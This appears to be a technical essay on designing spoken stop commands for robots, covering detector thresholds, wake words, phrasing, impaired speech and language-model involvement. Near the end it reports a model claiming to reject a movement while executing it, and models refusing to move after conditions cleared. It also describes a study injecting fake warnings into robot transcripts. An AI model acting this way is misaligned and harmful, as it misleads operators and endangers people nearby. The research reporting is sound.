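The simplest way to reduce false stops without missing more real ones is to ignore the detector when there is nothing to stop. Voice devices running ESPHome already do this, and Seeed Studio's *Control por voz para el hogar inteligente con Home Assistant* gives a working configuration for one of them. When a timer starts ringing, the software turns down any music by 20 decibels, enables the "stop" model and plays the ring. When the ringing ends, it disables the model and restores the music. If nobody says "stop", the ringing ends after 15 minutes.

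If a model makes one false detection per hour and listens only while timers ring, for a total of five minutes a day, it will silence a timer by mistake about every 12 days. If it listened around the clock in similar noise, it would make 24 false detections a day.

For a robot that moves for two of its eight hours, the false stops in the earlier example fall from eight to two, and the share of halts that are real rises from 18% to 47%. But the motors are loudest during those two hours, so false stops may be more frequent then than the eight-hour average.

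It can be dangerous to assume there is "nothing to stop" when a robot is still. Its gripper may have closed on someone's hand, or its arm may be about to carry out the next command in its queue. The software should therefore treat the robot as active whenever its joints have power or commands are waiting.

Switching the detector on late is another risk. The Seeed Studio configuration also enables "stop" during the device's spoken replies, but only after one second, so that short replies finish before it is enabled. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel 50 centimetres during that delay. The drone's detector would also lack the two seconds of earlier sound it uses to estimate the noise. A better design keeps the network running and ignores its output while the robot is inactive. Small voice devices have a reason to save computing power. Home Assistant reports that its device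 once used 72% of its processor while mixing music with a long announcement and running three detection models, though later software cut this to 35%. The drone's computer, however, has ample capacity to run its detector continuously.

Lin and colleagues go further and accept "stop" in every state. The commands "on" and "off" determine whether the drone obeys movement commands, but they do not affect "stop". This is sensible for a flying drone, which is never really at rest.

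### Slowing down before halting

A robot can also respond in proportion to the evidence, slowing down at a low score and halting at a higher one. Suppose that slowing down prevents half the harm of a missed stop and causes a tenth of the nuisance of a false one. With a miss still costing 100 times as much as a false stop, slowing down is better than carrying on when

p > 0.1 / (0.1 + 50) ≈ 0.2%,

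and halting is better than slowing down when

p > 0.9 / (0.9 + 50) ≈ 1.8%.

The robot then reacts to weaker evidence than before, yet halts completely less often.

Mining machines already respond to nearby workers in stages. The proximity systems that Swanson describes can slow or stop a machine, depending on which zone the worker is in. A US rule for continuous mining machines, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, requires the system to warn miners with sound and light before it stops the machine. *Mining Topic*, from the US occupational safety institute NIOSH, describes a system that tracks the worker's position and disables only the potentially hazardous motions. A robot arm could similarly be prevented from moving towards a person's face but still be allowed to retreat.

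This approach suits spoken stops less well than distance sensors. A sensor keeps measuring as the worker gets closer, but a person may say "stop" only once. If they see the robot slow down, they may assume the command worked and not repeat it. A robot waiting for a second "stop" would then speed up again. Slowing down also doesn't help someone the arm is already pressing against.

### Checking after the halt

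Alternatively, the small detector can halt the robot at once, and a larger one can then check the same recording and let the robot resume if the halt was a mistake. The check doesn't delay the halt, and it can use the words that follow, so the robot need not stay halted for long when someone says "stop sign". If most false stops become one-second pauses, they disrupt the robot's work much less, and the designer can set a lower threshold for the first detector.

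The check adds the risk of dismissing a real stop. Suppose the larger detector correctly dismisses 90% of false stops and wrongly dismisses 5% of real ones. On the example day, the false stops that need human attention fall from 8 to 0.8. But about once every 11 days, the robot starts moving again after someone has told it to stop. This can be worse than an ordinary miss, because a person who has seen the arm halt may lean in or reach for the cup. Offering a "resume" button or letting the arm back away slowly would be safer than restarting the task automatically.

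Some checks used in voice assistants would be particularly unsuitable for a robot. openWakeWord lets developers add a second stage that accepts only known voices, and warns that the system then becomes less likely to respond to new ones. This check could reject a "stop" from a visitor who has just noticed that the user is in danger. A language model could also serve as the second check.

### Saying "stop" twice

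A person who gets no response will usually say "stop" again. If the detector misses 15% of attempts, the chance that it misses two in a row seems to be 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. That is correct only if the two misses are independent. In general, for a miss rate m and a correlation ρ between the attempts, the chance is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With no correlation the result is 2.25%, and with perfect correlation it is 15%, so the second attempt gains nothing.

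Steady noise creates such a correlation. A detector that misses 60% of stops during the noisiest tenth of the day and 10% the rest of the time would have an average miss rate of 15%. But it would miss two attempts in a row 4.5% of the time, twice the 2.25% expected if misses were independent. During the noisy periods, which may well be when the motors are working hardest, it would miss both attempts 36% of the time.

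On the drone, a person could also easily shout "stop" twice before the noise estimate adjusts to a change of throttle. Repeating the word takes time too. If the person needs a second to notice that the robot hasn't stopped and 0.4 seconds to say the word again, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels another 70 centimetres. But the second "stop" will probably be louder, which should help unless shouting distorts the word.

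A designer could instead require the detector to detect "stop" twice before the robot halts. This would remove most false alarms from isolated noises, but the detector would have to catch both words. If the attempts were independent, a 15% miss rate would become 28%, so it is better to let either one halt the robot.

### Saying the robot's name first

Lin and colleagues found that nearby speech kept setting off their drone's detector even after they had improved its training. About 4% to 6% of isolated words that were not commands also triggered it. They recommend a wake word, which they conclude would help more than further work on audio preprocessing.

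Requiring the robot's name before "stop" could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the robot halts only if "stop" follows its name within two seconds, and the detector for each word has one false alarm per hour, independent of the other. The two would coincide about once in 1,800 hours. Mentions of a bus stop and most speech on television would no longer halt the robot. The actual rate would be somewhat higher, though, because people who live with a robot called Rudi will sometimes say things like "Rudi never stops".

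Requiring the robot's name before the stop word delays the stop and makes the detector more likely to miss it. At 0.4 seconds per word, "Hey Rudi" adds 0.8 seconds, during which a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 40 centimetres. The detector must also catch both the name and the stop word. If it catches each 85% of the time and the misses are independent, it catches only 72% of stops. The person also has to remember the name while an arm is coming towards them. A trained drone operator might manage that, but a visitor may never have learned the name.

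The wake-word recommendation makes most sense for the drone's other nine commands, because several are everyday words and a missed "left" is usually harmless. Lin and colleagues don't say whether "stop" should need the wake word too. On the wheelchair arm, "stop" works without the wake phrase that requests need.

The robot's name can still be useful as optional evidence. The software could halt on "stop" alone at the normal threshold and use a lower threshold for a few seconds after it detects the name. This would make "Rudi, stop" easier to recognise in noise without making "stop" alone any harder to recognise.

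## What happens when people phrase or voice a stop differently?

A detector trained only on "stop" normally doesn't respond to "wait", "no" or "hold on", however urgently somebody shouts them, and it halts the robot when somebody mentions a bus stop. How much this matters depends on what people say when they want a robot to halt, and there seems to be no good count of that. The closest figure comes from *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (Cao, Moon and colleagues, 2025), a study of people interrupting a robot that was talking rather than moving. It found that 57% of the interruptions meant to take over the conversation contained "stop" or the robot's name.

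### Why the detector ignores "wait" and fires on "bus stop"

One of the drone detector's twelve outputs indicates that the latest second of audio contains the word "stop", but none indicates that somebody wants the drone to halt. The detector has learned to reject "no" because Lin and colleagues label it "unknown", so each recording of it trains the network to raise the "unknown" score at the expense of "stop".

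The collection doesn't include "wait", "whoa" or "hold on", but the network will usually label them "unknown" too, because they sound more like other speech than like "stop". It is especially likely to ignore "whoa", because Warden included the similar word "wow" to test whether detectors ignore ordinary words. If the drone's error rate of about 5% on such words is split equally among its ten commands, a person shouting "wait" would halt it about once in 200 attempts.

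A scream lacks the hiss, click and closing "p" that give "stop" its shape in a spectrogram. The French "arrête" has a different shape, although French speakers also say "stop". The drone's commands include "go", so its detector could correctly find that word in "let go" and send a movement command. Even a robot that recognises the whole phrase needs to do more than halt, because a gripper closed on someone's hand has to open.

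A stop-word detector can also halt the robot too early, because it detects the stop word but not the phrase around it. In a sample instruction from *Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road* (2017), a participant asks a robot, "can you stop at the second door". The detector would halt the robot immediately, wherever it was.

More training can help a detector avoid false halts only when the word that rules out an immediate stop comes before "stop", as in "don't stop" and "bus stop". In "stop sign" and "stop at the second door", it comes afterwards, when a fast detector has already halted the robot.

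Even "don't stop" is difficult. At 0.4 seconds per word, the phrase lasts 0.8 seconds and fits into the drone's one-second window, so a designer could add recordings of it as negative examples. But the window keeps sliding, and within 0.6 seconds of the phrase ending it contains all of "stop" and none of "don't", so the detector may fire then. The software could ignore "stop" for a moment after recognising "don't stop", but it would also ignore "Don't! Stop!", which differs mainly in its rhythm. Halting for both is safer near a person's body.

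### What people say to halt or correct a robot

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from *The Dynamics of Action Corrections in Situated Interaction* (Raux and Nakano, 2010), in which 18 people worked in pairs in a simulated shop. One person in each pair steered a virtual humanoid robot and saw only what was near it. The other, the manager, saw the whole shop and gave directions by voice. Raux and Nakano divided the managers' speech into short units and marked those that corrected the robot. In 277 units, the manager objected to a wrong movement, as in "no no the other way".

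"Stop" was not among the ten most informative words about whether a manager was correcting the robot. "No" and "don't" were, but they are poor signals for a halt. Only a third of the units containing "no" were objections to a wrong movement, and 55% were not corrections at all. A robot that halted on every "no" would have halted needlessly about twice for every time it halted for a wrong movement. The speakers were talking almost entirely about the task, so the ratio would presumably be worse in a family kitchen.

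When the person steering failed to react, the manager's next correction was an exact repetition of the previous utterance 46% of the time. This is a problem for a detector with a short word list. A person whose "wait!" has no effect may well shout "wait!" again, which won't help if the detector was never trained on the word.

For *VoiceStick*, Henry, Rossato and colleagues (2026) recorded 29 pairs of French students working with a real drone. One student in each pair flew the drone while the other guided them from a separate room, with no prescribed vocabulary. The guides produced 2,421 distinct commands. Henry and colleagues searched part of the collection for obvious direction words and found 1,117 distinct utterances, of which 89 (8%) contained "stop" or "arrête".

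That 8% is a share of commands, not of people or of halts. It also doesn't measure how many guides asked for a halt in other words, because the researchers identified halts by searching for those two words. "Attends" ("wait") occurs in the recordings but is not on their list. The guides were speaking to another person, and some used polite questions they might not use with a machine.

Studies of instructions to robots show that "stop" is common and that people often combine it with other requests. *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue* (2018) analysed 1,981 instructions from 20 people. The shortest was "stop", and the average length was 7.3 words. Another was "stop. take a picture", which a stop-word detector would handle well if another component handled the picture request.

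Some people say nothing that a speech system could use. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of a coffee-making robot, people reacted to nearly 98% of the robot's errors but volunteered spoken information about only 58% of them. One participant leaned in, looked shocked and gestured after the robot failed to pick up a coffee pod. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), an actor played the robot, and people responded with laughter, smiles, frustration and attempts to teach. Sorting laundry and making coffee are rarely frightening, so these studies may reveal little about how people react when a gripper approaches their eye.

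For wheelchairs and assistive arms, the evidence is thinner still. In *An Intelligent Gesture Classification Model for Domestic Wheelchair Navigation*, 20 wheelchair users aged 55 to 70 guided a wheelchair with whatever speech or gestures came naturally, and the study recorded how often they used each command. These are the right people to study, but they were giving ordinary directions, so the counts describe planned stops at best. Xiao and Cossovich have tested only "stop", and their planned study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review when they published.

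In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, 21 people discussed a survival task and a political question with a robot called Luna, which sometimes talked for about a minute without pausing. If someone spoke over the robot and the transcript of their words contained "Luna" or "stop", it fell silent at once. The researchers classified 82 of the interruptions that the software handled as attempts to take over the conversation. Of these, 47 contained one of the two words, and the other 35 used different wording, such as a question or an objection. The result shows that people don't reliably choose the word a designer has in mind, although interrupting a speech is very different from stopping an arm.

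### How much does one word cover?

The chance that a stop request halts the robot depends on both wording and recognition:

chance of a halt = Σ (share of people using a wording × hit rate for that wording).

The sum covers every wording, including silence, and any wording the detector can't recognise adds roughly zero. Cao and colleagues' software caught 43 of the 47 interruptions containing its two words, a hit rate of 91%. There were 82 attempts in all, so it caught 52% of them by keyword.

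The shares in the next table are invented because nobody has measured them for urgent halts. At first, 70% of people say "stop", 15% use one of a few common alternatives such as "wait" or "whoa", and the rest say something else.

| Change | Calculation | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" only, 90% hit rate | 0.70 × 0.90 | 63% |
| Better detector, 95% hit rate | 0.70 × 0.95 | 66.5% |
| Perfect detector | 0.70 × 1.00 | 70% |
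| Common alternatives added, 90% hit rate | 0.85 × 0.90 | 76.5% |
| Training raises the share saying "stop" to 90% | 0.90 × 0.90 | 81% |

With these shares, detecting a few other words as well helps more than detecting "stop" perfectly. An engineer who measures only the hit rate for "stop" would not notice this, because everyone in that test says "stop".

### What each added word costs

Each word added to the detector causes more false stops, because similar sounds can trigger it and people sometimes say the word without wanting the robot to halt.

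The cost rule for thresholds also works for words. If people need λ stops per hour, and a fraction s of them use only the new word, which the detector catches with hit rate h, then the word is worth adding as long as its extra false stops per hour stay below

λ × s × h × (C_miss / C_false).

Suppose again that people need two stops in eight hours and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false stop. Adding a word that accounts for 5% of stops, with a 90% hit rate, is then worthwhile if it causes no more than about 1.1 extra false stops per hour (0.25 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 100). "Whoa" might stay within this limit in many homes, because people seldom say it in conversation.

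"No" would almost certainly not be worth adding to the detector's list. If people near the robot say it 12 times an hour for other reasons, a detector with a 90% hit rate adds nearly 11 false stops per hour. That many would be justified only if almost half of all stop requests used "no" without "stop" or another listed word. People would probably switch the detector off at a much lower rate of false stops. When somebody says "no, stop!", recognising "no" would halt the robot only about 0.4 seconds sooner.

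A robot could reduce false stops by accepting "no" only during the first three seconds of each new movement. In the virtual shop, managers objected to a wrong movement an average of 2.3 seconds after the robot had last started to move, compared with 3.8 seconds for speech that corrected nothing. With 20 new movements an hour, the robot would accept "no" for one minute in 60, and the 11 false stops would fall to about 0.2 if people said the word at random times. The robot would still ignore a later "no", so this rule can only supplement "stop".

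### Ways to cover more wordings

The remedies differ in what it takes to add a phrase and in how soon the robot can respond.

| Remedy | What adding a phrase requires | Earliest response | Can it use nearby words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer word list | many recordings, then new training | around the end of the word | only within its short window |
| Typed keywords | typing the phrase | around the end of the phrase, if run continuously | only within the phrase |
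| Enrolled keywords | a few recordings by the user | around the end of the phrase | only within the phrase |
| Intent from sound | labelled examples of the intent | after the utterance, in the version described below | yes |
| Transcript search | typing the phrase | when the text arrives | yes |
| Teaching users one word | telling every user | no change | no change |

**A longer word list** is the simplest extension of the fast path. Adding a few outputs to the network takes almost no extra computing time. Examples are harder to find, since Warden's collection has no recordings of "wait" or "whoa". If the software adds up the scores for all the halting words, it can also halt the robot when no single word scores high enough. For example, a sound that scores 0.4 for "stop" and 0.4 for "wait" counts as 0.8. The published tests of the drone and the wheelchair arm don't show how well a list of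 only halting words would work.

**Typed keywords** avoid the need for new recordings. *Keyword Spotting with Hyper-Matched Filters for Small Footprint Devices* (Segal-Feldman, Bradlow and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector made of two networks. The first converts the letters of a keyword into 1,024 weights, which act as a filter for that keyword. The second converts the audio into features, applies the filter and estimates whether the recording contains the word. The first network can run in advance on another computer, so for each phrase the robot needs to store only the filter.

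The detector's largest version missed 5% of the examples of ten words from Warden's collection, and the smallest missed 13%. None of these words came from the detector's training recordings. At the thresholds used, each version also wrongly accepted 5% of non-matching examples. That is far too many for a robot, since people speak about 150 words a minute, and a stricter threshold would cause more misses. Similar-sounding phrases are harder to tell apart. The smallest version had an equal error rate of 1.1% on an easy set of phrases and 10.8% on a set chosen to be confusing. It has 4.2 million parameters, which is small for speech recognition but over 70 times as many as the drone's smaller network.

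With **enrolled keywords**, the software stores a few recordings of the user saying a phrase and compares new audio with them. This works for any language and for sounds that have no spelling. Segal-Feldman and colleagues warn that these systems are very sensitive to changes in recording conditions, so a phrase recorded in a quiet bedroom may not match the same phrase spoken beside a running motor.

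**Intent detectors** classify what a speaker wants directly from the sound, without producing text. In *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users*, Henry, Rossato and colleagues (2026) trained one on the French drone recordings. They took an existing large speech network trained on French, left it unchanged and added a small classifier. During training, the classifier also learned to match a language network's output for the written transcript, which pushed it towards the meaning of the words. This raised accuracy from 82% to 93% on 250 clear commands.

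The intent detector took 7 milliseconds per command on a graphics processor and 106 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A system that transcribed the speech first took 202 milliseconds and was right 79% of the time. On a fuller set of 412 spontaneous utterances, the intent detector was right 82% of the time.

These results are promising for directions but do not yet show that the method can halt a robot. The detector has six classes for directions and one for "No Command". Stop requests fall under "No Command", along with speech that asks for nothing. A robot that halted on that class would therefore also halt for idle chatter. The times also start only after somebody has cut the recording into utterances, which average two seconds. A robot that heard "turn, turn, okay stop" would have to wait for the end of the sentence before it could react. Henry and colleagues plan a version that works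 on live audio, and a designer could add a "halt" class given enough examples of people asking a robot to halt.

They also suggest ignoring predictions with a confidence below 0.636, which would remove 73% of the errors. But 0.636 is the lower quartile for correct predictions, so this cutoff would also discard a quarter of them. Missing a correct command may be acceptable for "go left", which the user can repeat, but not for a stop.

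**Searching a live transcript** makes it easy to list dozens of phrases, including "hold on" and "let go", and to exclude "bus stop". The main drawback is delay, as the 1.4-second halt of the industrial arm showed. Transcription errors also caused all four of the keyword misses in Cao and colleagues' experiment. The online transcription service stalled for 35 seconds in one session, during which the software detected none of the participant's five interruptions. A transcript search is therefore a useful second method for catching unusual wordings, while the small detector still handles "stop".

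A system that accepts free speech may also respond to an unclear request with a question. The wheelchair in *Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair towards a clinically-functional outcome* does this when it can't identify a command. If the request might be a stop, it would be better for the system to halt before asking.

### Teaching people one word

Telling people to say "stop" takes almost no effort and adds no new words that could cause false stops. It seems to work under easy conditions. The statistical analysis by Krüger and colleagues appears to include stop times for 128 of the 132 trials in which their robot made a mistake. But the participants had received the instruction only minutes earlier, so the result doesn't show what they would shout a month later if the arm startled them.

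Some people are also reluctant to use the word. In interviews after Cao and colleagues' experiment, some participants said they liked having a designated way to stop the robot, but others felt uncomfortable saying "Luna" or "stop" because speaking that way to a person would be rude. People would probably overcome this reluctance if the robot were about to hit someone, but it could delay a stop when the danger is less obvious.

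The robot must also respond to the word as people expect. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, "stop" made a robot abandon its task and return to its starting position. That works when the robot is stuck, but someone standing in its way would expect it to freeze. Others may say "stop" to mean "pause", and expect the robot to carry on once a child has moved out of the way. Freezing suits both meanings, as long as the robot then waits for a clear instruction.

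A simple command set can make stopping the easiest action. In *Development of a Sensing Platform Based on Hands-Free Interfaces*, a wheelchair needs two words to move, such as "run" and "forward", but only "stop" to halt. Users could also practice halting the robot by voice at the start of each day, which would refresh the habit and reveal a dead microphone. This training would reduce the need for alternatives but not remove it, because visitors would still not know the word.

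### Shouting and fear

A detector can fail to recognise the right word because of how a person says it. Shouting raises the pitch as well as the volume, moves energy towards higher frequencies, and lengthens and strengthens the vowel more than the consonants. This makes the "s" and "p" that distinguish "stop" from similar words weaker relative to the vowel. A shout close to the microphone can also exceed its range and distort the signal.

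A frightened person may also draw out the word. A "stooop" that lasts 1.2 seconds doesn't fit into the drone's one-second window, so the network never receives the beginning and end together. Lin and colleagues play calm training recordings at different volumes, which reproduces neither the longer vowel nor the other changes.

In the virtual shop, managers spoke louder and at a higher pitch when objecting to a wrong movement than in any other kind of speech. Raux and Nakano attribute this to surprise and frustration. Their speech recogniser's confidence scores were also lowest on these corrections. Newer recognisers are much better than this 2010 system, but it is worrying that the most urgent speech was the hardest to recognise. Developers can prepare for such speech by asking volunteers to shout, and by stretching recordings and raising their pitch during training.

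A high-pitched or loud voice could also be evidence that the speaker wants the robot to stop. The software might lower the threshold for "stop" when someone is shouting, although shouting from a televised football match would then cause more false stops.

### Accents, languages and children

Segal-Feldman and colleagues tested their typed-keyword detector on pairs of people describing pictures to each other in English. At a 5% false-acceptance rate, the largest version missed 8.9% of keywords from native speakers and 14.1% from people who had learned English as a second language, about 1.6 times the rate. The smallest version missed 18.0% and 20.4%, respectively.

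A change of language matters more. The detector's best version had an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of about 95 out of 100 on the main European test. On four languages missing from its training data, the best score was 67. Henry and colleagues found a similar effect. Their intent detector reached 93% on clear French commands when built on a network specialised in French, but 68% with a general multilingual version. Individual pronunciation can matter too. One speaker's "à gauche" ("to the left") was recognised as "up", apparently because the vowel resembled the one in "haut".

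Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, which raises the resonant frequencies of their vowels. Young children also often say "top" instead of "stop". A developer who adds "top" to the negative examples to reduce false stops would train the detector to ignore these children. For a robot in a home with small children, it may be better to leave "top" out of the negative examples and accept some needless halts.

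### Impaired speech

The same conflict affects many people who would benefit most from an assistive arm, because conditions that weaken the arms can also weaken the muscles used for speech. The resulting impairment, dysarthria, can make speech slow, quiet or slurred. "Stop" requires a quick "s" and "t", then closed lips for the "p". Someone who can't produce these sounds clearly may say something closer to "top" or "dah", which a detector trained on typical speakers may label "unknown" every time.

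Tests with typical speakers can't show how well a system will recognize the speech of someone with dysarthria. In *Efficient Self-Attention Model for Speech Recognition-Based Assistive Robots Control*, four able-bodied people aged 22 to 35 tested voice control of a Jaco, a commercial arm for wheelchairs. The system needed no recordings of their voices, but it might need them from a user with dysarthria.

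An average hit rate can also hide poor detection for individual users. A detector could catch 95% of stops from nine users and 45% from the tenth and still average 90%. If the tenth user owns the arm, the 45% rate is the one that matters. Repeating the word would also help that person less than the average suggests, because many of the misses come from their voice.

Recordings of the user's own voice are probably the most promising remedy. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, all the people interviewed preferred voice control, and one expected the robot to learn his voice as his smart-home system had. A developer could record the user saying "stop" on several days, when rested and when tired, and with the arm's motors running. If the word is too hard to say, the user could choose a sound they can make reliably, such as a long vowel.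 The ordinary "stop" detector should keep running alongside the personal one so that caregivers and visitors can still halt the arm.

The final test should use the same voice. Twenty attempts, the number used in the wheelchair arm's test, would be too few. Even with no misses in 50 attempts, the true miss rate for that user could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Fifty repetitions may exhaust someone whose speech is weak, so it would make sense to spread them over a week. It would also make sense to repeat the test if the person's condition changes.

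## Should the language model have a say in the halt?

A language model should be able to halt the robot, but it should not be able to block or end a halt triggered by the stop-word detector. It can respond to wordings that the detector ignores, which may make up a large share of stop requests. But it is slow, and in tests models have ignored some warnings and halted the robot for others that were unverified. In one case, a model output a refusal to make a movement, but the software then carried it out. Most of this evidence comes from text or simulation, and researchers have usually tested only one way of halting the robot at a time.

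### Requests without the word "stop"

Someone whose fingers are in the robot's way may say "careful, my hand", which contains no stop word. What the speaker wants the robot to do depends on where the hand is. A language model that also receives camera images can in principle relate the words to the hand's position. It can also treat "don't stop" as a request to continue, because it processes the whole phrase.

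Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act*, tested spoken interruptions on a simulated robot arm controlled by a single model that handles speech, images and movement. While the arm worked, they played it commands such as "Pause here" and "Hold it right there". The model cancelled the action in 94.3% of these tests, and it kept working whenever they asked a general question. A detector trained only on "stop" would have ignored both phrases. The model still missed about one interruption in 18, and it processes speech in one-second blocks, so up to a second can pass before it starts processing a command.

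A smaller model might offer some of the same flexibility with less delay. In *EarlyCommit*, Khan (2026) trained a 421-million-parameter text classifier to predict, after each word of a request, which object the speaker wants. It takes 31 to 35 milliseconds per word. On instructions with synonyms or transcription slips it had not been trained on, it chose the correct object 56% to 77% of the time, compared with 30% to 47% for keyword matching. But it chose the wrong object in 4% to 5% of cases, while keyword matching never did.

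A designer could train a similar classifier to choose between "halt" and "carry on". It would still need a transcript, and Khan's speech recogniser, which updates every 0.3 seconds, releases a word only when two successive transcripts agree. The new classifier would so be slower than a stop-word detector, but probably much faster than a full language model. Khan tested the original classifier on generated text about objects on a table, with no stop requests and no physical robot.

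### How VITA-E learned to halt

VITA-E, the humanoid system with a standby copy of its model, is the best evidence that a model can halt a real robot. When the standby copy outputs a special halt token, the software breaks off the active copy's action loop and sends the robot a halt command.

Liu and colleagues had to teach the model to do this, so they inserted a new user message, such as "Stop!", at a random point in recordings of robot tasks. The correct output at that point was the halt token followed by a short spoken reply. To vary the wording, they showed a model pictures of the scene and asked it for different ways to interrupt the task.

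Before this training, the underlying model responded correctly to none of the emergency-stop requests in the test. After training, it responded correctly to all of them. One of the untrained model's typical failures on robot instructions was to reply that it could not interact with the physical world. A general-purpose model may therefore be unable to stop a robot until someone trains it on the robot's commands, even if it can discuss stopping fluently.

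All 30 emergency stops on the physical robot succeeded, though the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues call the stop instantaneous but don't report how long the robot took to stop moving after the request. The 2.26 seconds they report is the average delay of ten voice replies. A halt could be quicker than that, because the halt token comes first in the output and needs no speech synthesis.

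Another of their tests shows how a model might miss an unusual request. When users asked the robot to switch to a different task, it did so in 28 of 30 trials. In the other two, the model treated the new instruction as conversation and replied without changing what the robot was doing. If it made the same mistake with "careful, my hand", it would reply while the arm kept moving.

VITA-E halts the robot by interrupting the action model from outside, which is more dependable than relying on the model to stop itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* that models trained not to perform a certain task could still complete it if they took over when it was already partly done. Even when the task remained unfinished, the robot sometimes dropped what it was holding. Training the models to hold their position instead reduced completions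 of the unwanted task to 1.3%, with no recorded physical incidents. The tests used a standard set of manipulation tasks, not spoken stops, but if a robot is holding a hot drink, whether it holds still or lets go matters as much as how quickly it halts.

### Who is speaking, and to whom?

A model could also reduce false stops by recognising when a caregiver's remark is not meant for the robot. Xiao and Cossovich tested this on their wheelchair arm with 40 requests and 20 utterances that were ambiguous or not directed at the robot. The model handled 55 of the 60 correctly. One of the researchers spoke all 60, so the test did not include conversation between several people.

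Models do worse in busier settings. In *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial voice-and-video services on 130 recordings that humanoid robots had made of people talking near them. The services identified the right speaker 69% to 81% of the time. When they did, they correctly reported whether that person was addressing the robot or somebody else 38% to 82% of the time. Three of the five scored about 40% or lower on this two-way choice. Removing background noise from the recordings made speaker identification worse for all five.

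If the best service could cancel the detector's halts when it judged that "stop" was meant for somebody else, it would dismiss about 18% of real stop requests, assuming its errors were evenly spread. A "stop" meant for someone else can also be a good reason to halt, for instance when a parent shouts it at a child running towards the robot.

Voice assistants are similarly better at stopping than at carrying on when they should. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken language models that listen while they talk. When a user interrupted, the ten models in this part of the test stopped talking 95% to 100% of the time, but took between one and five seconds. The models were worse at ignoring speech that required no reaction. Across 14 models, the median rate of staying silent during irrelevant speech was 75%. In tests where a model should have kept talking while the user spoke,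 the four commercial models did so in 57% to 73% of cases. A robot that halted its arm as readily as these models stop talking would stop for many harmless remarks. But halting an arm is a different task, and a designer could train a model for it separately.

### What the model needs in order to listen

When a halt goes through the language model, it usually comes seconds after the word, and an online model can't respond at all when the connection fails. The model must also be receiving audio when the person speaks. The wheelchair arm's language model receives audio only after the wake phrase, so that private conversations never reach the online service. It therefore can't respond to a sudden "careful, my hand", even though it might interpret the words correctly if it heard them.

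To catch such requests, the designer must either send everything said in the room to an online service or run a model on the robot. VITA-E keeps a second copy of its model ready, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more computing power than a single model. A small robot arm's onboard computer may not have room for even one copy. The designer could instead let the model listen only while the arm moves near a person, which would limit both the computing power it uses and the amount of private speech it processes.

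### Do models follow stop rules reliably?

Even a model that receives the right information may not act on it. Bajrami and colleagues designed their benchmark to test whether language models obey five simple safety rules over a long session. One rule required the robot to stop when the camera disconnected, and another when a person came within half a metre. A third limited the robot to 30% of its maximum speed when a person was within one metre. The other two covered a low battery and the edge of the workspace.

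In the benchmark, four models each completed ten sessions of 100 commands, five with the full conversation history and five with a shortened one. The commands and sensor readings were text, so the benchmark measures whether models follow rules about sensors, not whether they respond to a spoken stop.

| Model | Violations in 500 commands, full history | Violations in 500 commands, shortened history |
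|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| qwen3:8b (run locally) | 156 | 51 |

These are small, inexpensive models, and the best current models would probably break fewer rules. But a model can be unpredictable. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini completed five identical sessions with 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 violations. An engineer who ran only the first session would have concluded that it was safe. Shortening the history made the online models faster and reduced their procedural errors, but it nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations.

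In one logged case, a person stood 0.6 metres from the robot when the operator asked it to move forward at half speed. GPT-4o-mini checked the sensors and wrote that it rejected the command, but it also sent the movement command at the requested speed. A robot may therefore announce "stopping now" and still be moving. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish between choosing an action, carrying it out and checking its result. For a halt, checking the result means confirming from the joint sensors that the arm is still.

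Models also failed by leaving the robot idle. After the camera reconnected, GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing to move for up to eight commands. In an early run, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its response, which left the robot unresponsive. Bajrami and colleagues then capped function calls at 20 per command. They conclude that ordinary software should enforce rules with clear triggers, and that models should handle instructions that are hard to program, such as not handing somebody a tool blade first. By the same reasoning, a detector should handle "stop" and leave "careful, my hand" to a model.

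### How models respond to unverified warnings

A voice-controlled robot often can't tell whether a warning comes from a person in danger, a television or somebody who wants to disrupt its work. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) measured how four models react to such warnings. Each model controlled a simulated home robot and received a picture of a room, a household task and a text transcript of nearby sounds. The researchers added short safety phrases to the transcript and recorded whether the model chose to stop. They did not use real audio.

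The bare word "stop" halted the robot in 10.4% of trials, and "robot must stop immediately" did so in 33.9%. These figures are averages across several system prompts (standing instructions to the model), some of which instructed the model to distrust the audio or require confirmation. They therefore understate how often a model would stop if its designers wanted it to obey such phrases.

A fairer comparison uses the prompt that treated audio as trustworthy. Even with this prompt and the five most effective phrases, the models halted 68% of the time on average, ranging from 45% to 84% by model. A stop-word detector halts the robot whenever it recognises the word, without weighing the request.

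The results for descriptive warnings are more worrying, since understanding them is the main reason to involve a model. In one version of the test, the warning "hand caught in mechanism" led to a halt in about 4% of trials across all the prompts. The pictures showed ordinary rooms, so the models may have discounted a warning that the scene did not support. But on a real robot, the arm could easily hide a trapped hand from the camera.

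Repetition didn't reliably help either. When Steinberg and Gal presented the same phrase three times instead of once, one model's halt rate fell from 70% to 43% and another's from 38% to 29%. The other two models' rates changed less. People often repeat exactly the same words when they get no response, so a model that treats repetition as a reason for doubt could fail to halt when the person is most insistent.

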